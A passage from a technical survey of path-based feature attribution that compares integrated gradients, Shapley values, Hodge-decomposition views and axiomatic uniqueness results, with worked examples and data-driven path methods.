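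Comparing outputs at the corners of a rectangle tests for path independence without derivatives. Suppose all features except i and j are fixed, i is either a or a′, and j is either b or b′. Changing i from a to a′ raises the output by F(a′, b) − F(a, b) if j is at b, and by F(a′, b′) − F(a, b′) if j is at b′. Path independence requires these two rises to be equal. If they are equal for every rectangle, each feature's effect never depends on the others, so F is additive. The function max(x, y) fails this test on the unit square, because changing x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when y = 0 but leaves it unchanged when y = 1.

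Agreeing on a type of path does not entirely remove the problem, as Cheng shows by comparing three items. Suppose the function is x₁x₂ and straight lines connect the points (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Feature 1 gets a share of 0 from (0,0) to (1,0) and 0 from (1,0) to (1,1), but 1/2 on the direct line from (0,0) to (1,1). The difference is the area of the triangle between the three points. A feature's integrated gradients computed in two stages, through an intermediate input, therefore need not add up to the value computed in one, although the totals across features always do.

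### Shapley values as an average over paths

One response to this dependence is to average over many paths. Suppose the features switch from their baseline values to their input values one at a time. Only one feature moves on each leg of such a path, so it receives the whole change in output on that leg. With n features there are n! possible orders, and the average of feature i's share over all of them is its Shapley value:

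φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [F(i and the features before it switched) − F(only the features before it switched)]

The sum runs over all orders. Ward and colleagues use this form to show that Shapley values, usually presented in game theory without mention of gradients, are also path integrals of the gradient. Computing them does not require the gradient, because the change on each leg is the difference between two model outputs. All the paths run along the edges of a box, so the outputs at the box's 2ⁿ corners are enough. For ten features there are 3,628,800 paths but only 1,024 corners.

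Sun and Sundararajan (2011) give an example from accounting in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. A firm buys goods abroad, and its spending is the amount it buys times the foreign price times the exchange rate. Between two quarters, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12, and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86.

The price's share depends on when it changes. It is 44 if the price changes first, 55 if only the amount has changed before it, 66 if only the exchange rate has, and 82.5 if the price changes last. Of the six possible orders, the price comes first in two and last in two, and each of the middle cases occurs once. The average is therefore

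(2 × 44 + 55 + 66 + 2 × 82.5)/6 ≈ 62.33

The same calculation gives about 8.58 to the amount and 15.08 to the exchange rate, and the three shares add up to 86. Depending on the order, a department that negotiates prices could be responsible for anything from 44 to 82.5 of the increase. The Shapley value gives a single share by weighting all orders equally.

### When the average agrees with integrated gradients

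In the spending example, integrated gradients gives the same three numbers, although it uses only the straight line. Ward and colleagues prove that the two methods agree whenever the model has the form

F(x) = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ mᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ

This is an additive model plus products of two features. The additive part gives the same shares on every path. For a product of two features, the straight line cuts the rectangle between baseline and input into two triangles of equal area. The mixed partial is constant, so by the area rule the route above the line gives feature 1 more than the straight line does, and the route below gives it less by the same amount. The average of the two routes therefore equals the straight-line share.

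With more features, Ward and colleagues pair each order with its reverse. The surfaces between the straight line and the two paths have the same shape but opposite orientations, so the differences cancel again.

Sun and Sundararajan had already proved a wider result, which also covers the three-way product in the spending example. In their terms, a multilinear function is a sum of products in which no feature appears more than once in the same product, such as x₁x₂ + 4x₁x₂x₃. They show that the Shapley value and integrated gradients agree for all baselines and inputs exactly when F is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. For x₁x₂x₃, the share of x₁ on the straight line from r to s is

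(s₁ − r₁) × (2r₂r₃ + 2s₂s₃ + r₂s₃ + s₂r₃)/6

The fraction is the average of x₂x₃ along the line. It is also a weighted average of x₂x₃ over the four combinations of old and new values of x₂ and x₃. The weights are 1/3 when both values are old, 1/3 when both are new, and 1/6 for each of the two mixed combinations. Each weight is the proportion of orders in which x₁ changes when x₂ and x₃ have those values, so the Shapley value is the same.

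Sun and Sundararajan prove the converse first for two features. If the methods agree for every baseline and input, then the mixed partial has equal integrals over the two triangles of every rectangle, which is possible only if it is constant. With more features, the mixed partial for i and j must not depend on i or j, but it may depend on other features. For example, in x₁x₂x₃, the mixed partial for x₁ and x₂ is x₃.

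The function x₁x₂² breaks this condition because its mixed partial, 2x₂, depends on x₂. On the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1), its gradient is (t², 2t²), so integrated gradients gives shares of 1/3 and 2/3. The shares are (0, 1) if x₁ changes first and (1, 0) if x₂ changes first, and the Shapley values average these to 1/2 and 1/2. The area rule explains why integrated gradients differs from the Shapley values. The integral of 2x₂ is 1/3 over the triangle below the diagonal and 2/3 over the triangle above it, so the diagonal's shares are not halfway between those of the other two paths.

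The methods can also agree by coincidence for a single baseline and input. For example, x₁²x₂² treats its two features alike, so both methods give each feature 1/2 at (1,1). The theorem therefore has to consider all baselines and inputs.

Ward and colleagues point out that changing the scale of a feature can change its integrated gradients but not its Shapley value. Suppose someone records the second feature of x₁x₂² as u = x₂². The model becomes x₁u, and integrated gradients now gives 1/2 to each feature, because a straight line in x₁ and u is a curve in x₁ and x₂. The Shapley values stay at 1/2 because they use only the start and end values of each feature. This is an advantage when the scale of a feature is arbitrary, as with a quantity that people sometimes report as a logarithm.

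However, Shapley values rely on corners that combine some features from the input with others from the baseline, which may be unlike anything in the model's training data. In experiments by Ward and colleagues, this made Shapley values less stable than straight-line attributions.

Other methods fall on a continuous range between the Shapley value and integrated gradients. Sun and Sundararajan divide the box between baseline and input into a grid of smaller boxes, then average over random routes that follow the grid's edges and never turn back. With no subdivision, this average is the Shapley value. As the grid becomes finer, the routes concentrate around the diagonal, and for sufficiently regular functions the average approaches integrated gradients.

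### Marginal contributions as a field on a cube

*Hodge Decomposition and the Shapley Value of a Cooperative Game* (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017) develops a version of the same theory without derivatives. A cooperative game assigns a value v(S) to every group S of players, with value 0 for the empty group. An attribution problem becomes a game if the players are the features and v(S) is the rise in output when the features in S switch to their input values.

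The groups are the corners of a cube with one dimension per player, and each edge represents one player joining a group. The discrete gradient of v assigns to each edge the change in v along it. To isolate player i, Stern and Tettenhorst keep these values on the edges where i joins and put 0 on the others. The result is the counterpart of the field with one non-zero component.

The full gradient sums to v(N) along any route from the empty group to the group of all players, N, because the intermediate values cancel. Player i's field, summed along the same route, gives only i's marginal contribution, which is the change in value when i joins and generally depends on who has already joined.

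Stern and Tettenhorst prove that the marginal contributions form a gradient for every player only if the game is inessential, meaning that each group is worth the sum of what its members are worth alone. As in the continuous case, if player i's field is a gradient, its sum is the same along every route, so i contributes the same amount to every group as it does to the empty one, which is v({i}). If this holds for all players, the value of any group is the sum of its members' individual values, so an inessential game is the discrete version of an additive model.

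For other games, a gradient can only approximate player i's field. Stern and Tettenhorst choose the function vᵢ on the corners, with value 0 at the empty group, that minimizes the sum of squared differences between its gradient and the field. They prove that vᵢ(N) is player i's Shapley value.

The proof uses the Hodge decomposition, which splits any set of numbers on the edges into a gradient and a remainder. If the numbers represent a flow, the remainder's inflow equals its outflow at every corner. The two parts are perpendicular to each other, and the gradient part is the gradient closest to the original numbers, found by projection.

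The product x₁x₂ on the unit square is again the simplest example. As a game, it has two players who earn 1 together and nothing alone. Lim (2023), in *Hodge Allocation for Cooperative Rewards*, lists the values of v₁ for this game as 1/4 for player 1 alone, −1/4 for player 2 alone and 1/2 for both. The differences in v₁ along the four edges form the gradient closest to player 1's field.

| Step | Player 1's field | Closest gradient | Remainder |
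|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 joins the empty group | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Player 2 joins player 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Player 2 joins the empty group | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Player 1 joins player 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Player 1's field sums to 0 along one route to the full group and to 1 along the other. The closest gradient sums to 1/2, the Shapley value, along both. The projection removes the remainder, a flow of 1/4 on each edge of the square, up the route where player 2 joins first and back down the other. This flow made player 1's share depend on the path, and its circulation is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which equals the integral of the mixed partial of x₁x₂ over the square.

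Stern and Tettenhorst's main example is the glove game. Player 1 has a left-hand glove, and players 2 and 3 each have a right-hand glove. A pair sells for 1, and single gloves are worthless. Player 1 adds 0 when joining first, which happens in two of the six orders, and adds 1 in the other four, so player 1's Shapley value is 2/3. Players 2 and 3 each complete a pair in one order, so each gets 1/6.

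The projection gives the same three values and also shows how far player 1's contributions are from being a gradient. Player 1 actually contributes 0 to the empty group and 1 to every other group. In the closest gradient, player 1 contributes 5/12 to the empty group, 5/6 to player 2 or player 3 alone, and 11/12 to both together. This gradient also assigns −5/24 to the step where player 2 joins the empty group, although player 1 does nothing in that step.

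Negative values like this one, for a player who has not joined, look odd in a game where no group loses money. Lim interprets them by letting players leave as well as join. In the two-player game, suppose the group starts empty and at each step one player, chosen at random, joins or leaves, until player 2 is there alone. With probability 1/4, the last step is player 1 leaving the pair, which lowers the value by 1. Otherwise, player 1's contributions add up to 0. Player 1's average total is therefore −1/4, the value in Lim's list. If the process instead stops at the full group, each player's average total is their Shapley value.

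### Shapley residuals

The remainder also measures how much information the Shapley value leaves out. In 2021, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, proposed reporting it alongside the value itself. The Shapley residual of feature i is

rᵢ = (field of i's marginal contributions) − (closest gradient)

The residual has one number for each edge of the cube, and its length as a vector indicates how strongly feature i interacts with the others in the game. If the residual is zero, i contributes the same amount to every group. The residuals of all the features add up to zero on every edge, because the features' fields add up to the gradient of v, and so do the gradients closest to those fields.

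Kumar and colleagues compare two models, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, at the input (1,1,1). They use KernelSHAP, a common method that replaces the features outside a group with values from a dataset and averages the outputs, so there is no single baseline. If the features are independent and have mean zero, all three Shapley values are 1 in both models. But in the second model, a small increase in x₂ raises the output twice as much as the same increase in x₁. The residuals also differ between the models. They are all zero in the first, while in the second x₁ is the only single feature with a zero residual. The residual for the pair x₂ and x₃ is also zero, which shows that they interact only with each other.

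A Shapley value of zero can be especially misleading. Kumar and colleagues imagine an admissions rule that scores applicants by g + d − 2gd, where g encodes the applicant's gender and d the department, each as 1 or −1. For an applicant with g = d = 1, gender adds 1 to the average score if the department is unknown and subtracts 1 if it is known. The Shapley value averages these two effects, so it is 0 for gender even though the decision depends on it.

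The same effect appeared in a trained model. The data consisted of 20,560 records from an office, and the model, a decision tree with at most three levels, used the light level and the hour to predict whether the room was occupied. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.991 on test data (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). For a record with a light level of 320 at hour 10, the average predictions were as follows:

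| | Light unknown | Light = 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Hour unknown | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Hour = 10 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Learning the light level raises the prediction by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The Shapley value of light is the average, −0.04, which is small only because the two effects have opposite signs. They differ by 0.40, and the projection spreads this circulation evenly over the four edges, leaving a residual of size 0.10 on each. The Shapley value discards this residual, which is more than twice the size of the value itself.

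This example has two features and four corners, but the number of corners doubles with each additional feature. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features, which gives the cube between about a million and a billion corners. An image with thousands of pixels far exceeds that limit unless someone first groups the pixels into a few regions. Kumar and colleagues also leave open whether seeing the residuals helps people make better decisions, since Shapley values are easy to misread.

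## Axioms proposed for choosing one path

The gradient theorem does not determine each input's share of the change in the network's output, so several researchers have tried to set the shares with axioms, which are properties they think every attribution should have. If only one method satisfies all the axioms, the choice is settled. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment to choose between methods. For example, if deleting the pixels with the highest attributions lowers the network's score, those pixels may have mattered, or the score may have dropped because the network was never trained on images with holes in them.

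| Axiom | Requirement | A method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If baseline and input differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature's share is not zero | The plain gradient, which is 0 in a saturated network |
| Dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on gets 0 | Dividing the total equally among all features |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | DeepLIFT (example below) |
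| Linearity | The shares for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G | The absolute value of the gradient: x and −x each score 1, but their sum scores 0 |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the total | The plain gradient, which adds up to 2 for x₁x₂ at (1,1) |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their shares are equal | Changing x₁ first and then x₂, which gives 0 and 1 for x₁x₂ |
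| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's unit or zero point leaves the shares the same | The plain gradient, which is 1.8 times larger for a temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit |

DeepLIFT works backwards through a network, as backpropagation does. In its basic version, called Rescale, it replaces the derivative at each unit with a ratio: the change in the unit's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in the unit's own input. Sundararajan and colleagues test it on two networks that always give the same output:

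f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

With baseline (0,0) and input (3,1), the output of both networks rises from 0 to 1. In f, the input of the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and the shares are 3/2 and −1/2. In g, the input of the outer ReLU rises by 1, so the ratio is 1. The output of the inner ReLU for x₁ rises by 2, so the shares are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 3/2 and −1/2 for both networks. This example shows that the Rescale version is not implementation invariant, although one of the tables in Sarpong and Commey lists it as such.

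Completeness implies sensitivity for monotone paths but not for every attribution method, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that completeness implies sensitivity because, if only one feature differs, it must account for the whole change. A counterexample is F = x₁(1 − x₂), which rises from 0 to 1 between (0,0) and (1,0), along a path that goes through (0,1) and (1,1). On this path, x₁ changes only while x₂ = 1, where x₁ has no effect, so its share is 0. The output rises only when x₂ returns from 1 to 0, so x₂ gets all the credit. The shares add up to the total change, as completeness requires, but they violate sensitivity because x₁ is the only feature that differs between the endpoints and it gets no credit.

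### Cost sharing and Friedman's theorem

Economists had already studied the same problem as cost sharing. Several customers use one facility, xᵢ is the amount customer i demands, and F(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands. The Aumann–Shapley method, which goes back to a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, increases all the demands in proportion from zero to their final values. Each customer pays the amount they demand times its average marginal cost along this path, which is the integrated gradients formula with a baseline of zero.

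Suppose two towns draw 3 units and 1 unit of water, and the total cost is the cube of the total demand, which is 4³ = 64. When both demands have reached a fraction t of their final values, the marginal cost is 3(4t)² per unit. This averages 16 from t = 0 to t = 1, so the towns pay 3 × 16 = 48 and 1 × 16 = 16.

In 2004 Eric Friedman proved a theorem about which cost-sharing methods satisfy the basic axioms. As Lundstrom and colleagues restate it, the theorem assumes that:

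- the baseline is zero demand, which costs nothing;
- the cost has continuous partial derivatives and never falls when a demand rises;
- no customer's share is negative.

Under these assumptions, a method satisfies completeness, dummy and additivity (the shares for F + G are the sums of those for F and G) exactly when it is a weighted average of path attributions along monotone paths. The weights can depend on the demands but not on the cost function. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are both such averages, and integrated gradients puts all the weight on the straight line. Implementation invariance holds automatically because the theorem is about cost functions, not the programs that compute them.

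Sundararajan and colleagues applied Friedman's theorem to neural networks and concluded that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. But the theorem doesn't apply when shares can be negative, as they must be for networks, whose output can fall when a feature rises. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the conclusion is false if "path methods" means averages over monotone paths, as it does in Friedman's theorem. The path that goes once around the unit square before following the diagonal satisfies all four axioms, but gives x₂ a negative share of x₁x₂. No monotone path from (0,0) to (1,1) does that, so no average of such paths can either.

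It may still be true that every method satisfying the four axioms is an average over paths. Lundstrom and colleagues left this as a conjecture for paths of bounded length, but they proved a weaker result. If a method satisfies linearity and dummy and F is differentiable, feature i's share depends only on the baseline, the input and the function ∂F/∂xᵢ. This holds because, if F and G have the same partial derivative for feature i, F − G does not depend on xᵢ. Dummy therefore gives feature i a share of 0 in F − G, and by linearity its shares in F and G are equal.

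To recover Friedman's conclusion, they add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls along any monotone path from baseline to input, no share is negative. With this addition, completeness, linearity and dummy hold exactly for weighted averages over monotone paths. The proof has three steps:

1. Shift and flip the features so that the baseline is zero and every feature increases.
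2. Add a linear function c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ that is steep enough to stop the output from ever falling, and apply Friedman's theorem to the sum.
3. Subtract the shares of the linear function, which are cᵢxᵢ on every path.

This works for functions with continuous partial derivatives. Lundstrom and colleagues extend it to networks built from ReLUs and analytic layers (an analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point), if the shares are defined and almost none of the paths spend any time on a kink.

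The repaired theorem still leaves most of the choice open, because monotone paths can divide the total for x₁x₂ in any proportion.

### Does symmetry select the straight line?

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. To prove this, they took a monotone path from (0,0) to (1,1) that leaves the diagonal and looked for a symmetric function whose two features get unequal attributions along it. The function they chose has two conflicting values at some points, so Lerma and Lucas replaced it with a product g(x₁)g(x₂). Suppose the path is above the diagonal between (u,u) and (v,v). Let g be 0 up to u, rise with slope 1 until v, and stay constant after that. Along the path, the output changes only between those two points. In the square with those points as opposite corners, the attribution to x₁ is the area below the path and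 the attribution to x₂ is the area above it. The area below is larger, so x₁ gets more than x₂, which breaks symmetry.

This shows that the path must follow the diagonal when the two features start at the same value and end at the same value. Symmetry has no bearing on other cases, such as a path from (0,0) to (1, 1/2). Lerma and Lucas use this gap to construct a counterexample. For a path from (p₁,p₂) to (q₁,q₂) on which both features increase, they take the straight line and add t(t − 1)K to each coordinate, where

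K = (p₁ − p₂)² + (q₁ − q₂)²

K is zero whenever the symmetry axiom applies, so the path is straight in those cases and satisfies the axiom. For the endpoint (1, 1/2), K is 1/4 and the path is ((3t + t²)/4, (t + t²)/4). The inputs' shares of x₁x₂ are 11/48 and 13/48, whereas a straight path gives 1/4 each. Lerma and Lucas call the example artificial and see no reason to stop using straight lines. They argue that symmetry alone does not rule out other paths.

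They meant all these curves to be monotone, but not all of them are. On the way to (1, 0.1), for instance, x₂ first falls below 0. The 2023 preprint of *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* has a simpler example that is always monotone:

γᵢ(t) = bᵢ + (xᵢ − bᵢ) t^((xᵢ − bᵢ)²)

Two features that move the same distance move at the same rate throughout, so symmetry holds. From (0,0) to (1, 1/2), however, x₂ covers most of its distance early, and the shares are 0.4 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂.

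The preprint shows that strengthening the axiom isn't enough to single out the straight line either. The stronger version requires that, if F is symmetric in two features, swapping their values in both the input and the baseline also swaps their shares. A method can satisfy this and still follow the straight line everywhere except from (1,0) to (2,1), where it goes through (2,0), and from (0,1) to (1,2), where it takes the mirror-image route through (0,2). The stronger axiom compares these two routes only with each other, so it cannot rule them out.

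Together with symmetry, affine scale invariance forces the path to be a straight line whenever every feature differs between the baseline and the input. In that case, changing the unit and zero point of each feature can turn the baseline into (0,…,0) and the input into (1,…,1). The axiom requires the attributions to stay the same under this change, so the original path must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the path between those two points. Symmetry applies to every pair of features there, so that path is the diagonal, which remains straight when rescaled and shifted.

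This result compares only methods that use a single monotone path. The Shapley value also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, but it averages over many paths. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* prefers a single path because it takes less computation, a practical reason that doesn't establish which attributions are right. Sundararajan and colleagues had already illustrated the difference with min(x₁, x₂), using baseline (0,0) and input (1,3). Because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the straight line, integrated gradients gives it the entire total of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because it averages over both orders of changing the features, and the output rises only at the second change. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the preference for one answer over the other as "somewhat subjective".

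### Four characterisations of integrated gradients

The published version of *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2025) proves four uniqueness theorems, including the symmetry result.

| Theorem | Methods compared | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Attributions along one monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| Proportionality | All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
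| Symmetric monotonicity | All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| Monomials | All methods with a baseline | A fixed division for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

The monomial theorem covers only analytic functions. The other three theorems also cover networks with ReLUs wherever integrated gradients is defined. It is undefined, for example, for max(x, y) on the diagonal. For networks with ReLUs, the symmetric monotonicity theorem also requires either non-decreasing positivity or a version of its main axiom that uses small finite changes instead of derivatives.

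When the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each feature's share to be proportional to its value. The shares of 48 and 16 in the water example satisfy this because they are in the same ratio as 3 and 1. The Shapley value doesn't satisfy it. If the larger town joins first, it pays 27 and the smaller town pays 37. If the smaller town joins first, it pays 1 and the larger town pays 63. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so the larger town pays 45 and the smaller town 19, which is not a 3 to 1 ratio. Sundararajan and Amir Najmi used proportionality in a uniqueness claim in 2020, but their proof also relied on cost-sharing results that assume non-negative shares. Non-decreasing positivity repairs the proof. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* concedes that proportionality makes more sense for sharing costs than for explaining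 models. A model's features often aren't interchangeable the way litres of water are.

Symmetric monotonicity compares shares per unit of change, Aᵢ/(xᵢ − bᵢ). If ∂F/∂xᵢ is never greater than ∂G/∂xⱼ between baseline and input, feature i's share per unit in F must not be greater than feature j's in G. A feature that does not change gets 0. For example, if F = x₁x₂² and G = x₂³/3, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), then ∂F/∂x₁ and ∂G/∂x₂ both equal x₂², so the two shares per unit must be equal. In G, dummy and completeness give x₂ the whole total of 1/3, so the share of x₁ in F is also 1/3, which leaves 2/3 for x₂. Integrated gradients gives these same shares, but the Shapley values are different.

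The axiom does this by making a strong assumption. In G, x₂ receives its share while passing through every value from 0 to 1. Requiring x₁ to receive the same share in F means treating x₂ as if it also passed evenly through those values while x₁ moved. This happens on the straight line, but on the edges of the square x₂ stays at 0 or 1 while x₁ moves. The weaker axiom of monotonicity, which compares the same feature in two models, does not have this effect, because every average over monotone paths satisfies it.

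The monomial theorem requires that a product of powers, such as (x₁ − b₁)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − b₂), be divided among the features in proportion to their exponents. If both features are 2 above their baseline values, the total to divide is 2¹⁰¹. Integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, while the Shapley value gives half to each. To extend this rule to other functions, the theorem also requires the shares for successive Taylor polynomials around the baseline to approach the shares for the function.

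The paper assumes that this is possible for every analytic function, but a Taylor series may not converge as far as the input. For example, the sigmoid's Taylor series around 0 diverges beyond π. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 4, the shares for the polynomials do not converge, although integrated gradients is well defined for the sigmoid itself. Even integrated gradients violates the continuity condition in this case, so the theorem must also assume that the series converges all the way to the input.

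### Changes of coordinates

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a 2024 post by an AI safety organisation, argues for the straight line in a different setting, where the question is how much each component of one hidden layer contributes to a value in a later layer. A hidden layer's activations form a vector, and the post argues that any structure that matters should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it. It adds a fifth axiom to linearity, completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. If someone rotates the axes so that the first points along the activation vector, the first component should get all the credit and the others none.

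The proof sketch uses a function that penalises leaving the line. With two dimensions and a baseline of zero, let y₁ be the coordinate along the activation and y₂ the one perpendicular to it. The function is then

F = y₁ exp(−y₂²)

At the input, y₂ is 0 and y₁ is the length L of the activation vector, so the total is L. The share of y₁ along a path is the integral of exp(−y₂²) with respect to y₁. On a path that is monotone in the original coordinates, y₁ only increases. If the path leaves the straight line, exp(−y₂²) is below 1 for part of the way, so the share of y₁ is less than L and the share of y₂ is the rest. For the activation (1,1) and the path through (1,0), the total is about 1.41, and the shares of y₁ and y₂ are about 1.21 and 0.20.

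This calculation is correct, and it extends to more dimensions with a small change. The sketch relies on no monotone path giving a perpendicular direction negative credit. With several perpendicular directions, one can get negative credit, but the sum of their credits is still positive for every path that leaves the line, so averaging over paths cannot make that sum zero.

More seriously, the axiom as worded does not exclude the Shapley value. In the rotated coordinates, the baseline is (0,0) and the input is (L,0). Only y₁ changes, so the Shapley value calculated in those coordinates assigns all of the attribution to y₁, as does every other average over monotone paths. The sketch gets a different result because it takes a path that is monotone in the original coordinates and reuses it in the rotated ones, which assumes that the path is the same curve in any coordinates.

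Making this assumption explicit allows a shorter argument. If the path depends only on its two endpoints and not on any particular set of axes, then reversing every direction perpendicular to the line between the endpoints must leave the path where it is, because it leaves both endpoints where they are. Only a path that stays on the line has this property. This argument does not need Friedman's theorem, which Apollo Research uses in the form that fails for networks without non-decreasing positivity.

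The assumption is plausible for a hidden layer whose axes have no special meaning, but much less plausible for features like a patient's age and blood pressure. An explanation in terms of a rotated mixture of those two would be of little use.

The axiom also has an awkward consequence, which one of the post's authors concedes in the comments. Under the axiom, the direction in the layer that mattered for a single input is always the direction of the activation itself. Every activation vector would then be its own feature, which the author calls "clearly nonsense". In that basis, the only non-zero share equals the total, so the attribution adds no information to it.

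The axiom fixes the path but not the basis, and the basis then determines the split. For x₁x₂ at (1,1), integrated gradients gives 1/2 to each feature in the original coordinates, but (1, 0) in coordinates whose first axis is aligned with the activation. If the first axis is at an angle φ to the activation, the shares are cos²φ and sin²φ. Rotating the axes can therefore produce every split that monotone paths can produce in the original coordinates.

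Apollo Research looks for a small set of directions that the network reuses across many inputs, and combines the attributions for those inputs by taking their root mean square. The combined scores no longer satisfy completeness, but Apollo reports that they work well enough in practice.

Choosing a baseline is also difficult. If it is zero in every layer, a sigmoid maps 0 to 1/2, so one layer's baseline does not produce the next layer's. Average activations have a similar problem, because a layer's average output is usually not its output for the average input. The post says its authors have no principled way to choose.

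### Should the shares add up at all?

Another commenter on the post rejects completeness. This commenter does not think the derivative at the baseline should matter, doubts that anyone needs completeness, and believes that no sensible method has it. The commenter holds the same view of attribution in general, including credit for decisions. Someone replies that completeness keeps attributions properly normalised, and that unbounded scores hardly count as attributions. Both say they are not very confident.

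The product x₁x₂ shows why someone might doubt completeness. At (1,1), setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. It is sensible to ask how much the output would fall without a given feature, and the answer is 1 for each, which adds up to 2. Completeness requires the two attributions to sum to 1, so they cannot both equal the fall in output.

The reply is right that scores need some scale if people are to compare them, but this supports normalisation in general. Dividing all the scores by their largest absolute value would also bound them. Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness more narrowly, as desirable when people use the model's output as a number and not just to pick the top label. If a model sets an insurance premium, for example, a customer may want a breakdown that adds up to the difference between their premium and a standard one, which requires completeness.

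Completeness also connects the other axioms to the conservative total. The signed gradient satisfies linearity, dummy and, for smooth networks, implementation invariance without using a path or a baseline. If completeness is dropped, the shares need not come from a line integral, so there is no need to choose a path.

### The assumptions that remain

In a July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They list five choices that can determine an attribution: how to represent a missing feature, the baseline, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. They accept that integrated gradients has a stronger case because several sets of axioms lead to it, but object that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

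That objection applies to the symmetry theorem, which only compares single paths. It doesn't apply to the theorems for proportionality and symmetric monotonicity, which start from all methods with a baseline and derive the straight line. Their assumption is in the axiom itself, which people can reasonably reject.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations* also doubts that there is a single best method, and notes that in cost sharing no method can have every desirable property. It suggests using the less common axioms to judge when integrated gradients is suitable. For example, two towns that share a water supply have a good reason to accept proportionality, and so to divide the bill 48 to 16, but a doctor who wants to know how much a patient's age and blood pressure each contributed to a diagnosis has no such reason.

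## Paths taken from data, causes and training

Another way to determine each feature's share of the attribution is to choose a meaningful path, such as a route through realistic inputs or a change that actually happened. Ward and colleagues treat a path as a claim about how one input could turn into another. If the probabilities of small changes are known, they suggest taking the most probable sequence of steps from baseline to input. On this view, the straight line assumes that steps in all directions are equally likely, and the Shapley value assumes that features change one at a time, each in a single step. The Shapley assumption suits players joining a team, because a player either joins or doesn't, but most features vary continuously.

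### One-at-a-time paths and missing data

Ward and colleagues tested what happens when a path crosses a region with little data. They drew 600 training points from two bell-shaped clusters centred on (0,0) and (1,1). Both clusters stretch along the diagonal, so few points lie near the corners (1,0) and (0,1). They trained a large collection of randomised decision trees to sort the points into two classes. They then explained its predictions for 20 points on the diagonal, using the 600 training points as baselines and averaging the results. They repeated this after adding background points, spread evenly over the wider region, to the training data.

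| Background points | Ratio of feature 1's credit to feature 2's, Shapley value | Same ratio, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1 | About 1 |
| 25 | Starts to rise | Rises less |
| 100 | Above 2 | Little changed |
| 200 | Up to 6 | Fairly stable |

The paths that change one input at a time pass through the two corners without data, where a few extra data points can change the model a lot. The straight line mostly stays among the data, so Ward and colleagues recommend it when there is no better reason to choose a path. They don't think either method is better in general.

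The formula that generated the classes almost certainly puts (1,0) in the same class as (1,1), and (0,1) in the same class as (0,0). Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 therefore switches the class whether x₂ is 0 or 1, and changing x₂ between those values has no effect, so the Shapley value for the true function between (0,0) and (1,1) gives all the credit to feature 1. The straight-line path gives each feature half because it crosses the class boundary at (1/2, 1/2), where the two features matter equally.

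With 25 background points, the Shapley values depend heavily on which points are drawn. But the later rise to 6 is toward the true function's value, so much of it probably reflects what the model had learned about the corners. The straight-line result was stable because the line missed the corners.

### Paths through realistic inputs

Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images, often pictured as a thin curved surface and called the data manifold. A straight line from a black image to a photograph can leave this surface. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) stays closer to it by using a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a short list of numbers and reconstruct them. The method finds the shortest curve between two images on the surface that the autoencoder has learned and integrates the gradient along that curve, so how realistic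 the path is depends on how accurately the autoencoder models real images.

Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, build a path from real people instead. Their model predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and genotypes. At each genetic variant a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of the alternative form, and the model looks up a learned embedding for that number. It has no embedding for half a copy, so the gradient does not exist along a straight line between two genotypes. A straight line between the embeddings does have a gradient, but it can pass through combinations that nobody in the study carries. Their algorithm has four steps:

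1. Link each person in the training data to the k people whose genotypes differ from theirs at the fewest variants.
2. Choose a person without the disease as the baseline, and find the shortest route through these links to the person being explained.
3. Join the embeddings of successive people on the route with straight segments, and integrate the gradient along them.
4. Repeat this for several baselines and average the shares.

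Each person on the route must match both endpoints at the variants where the endpoints agree, so those variants receive no credit. If no such route exists, the algorithm uses a single straight segment.

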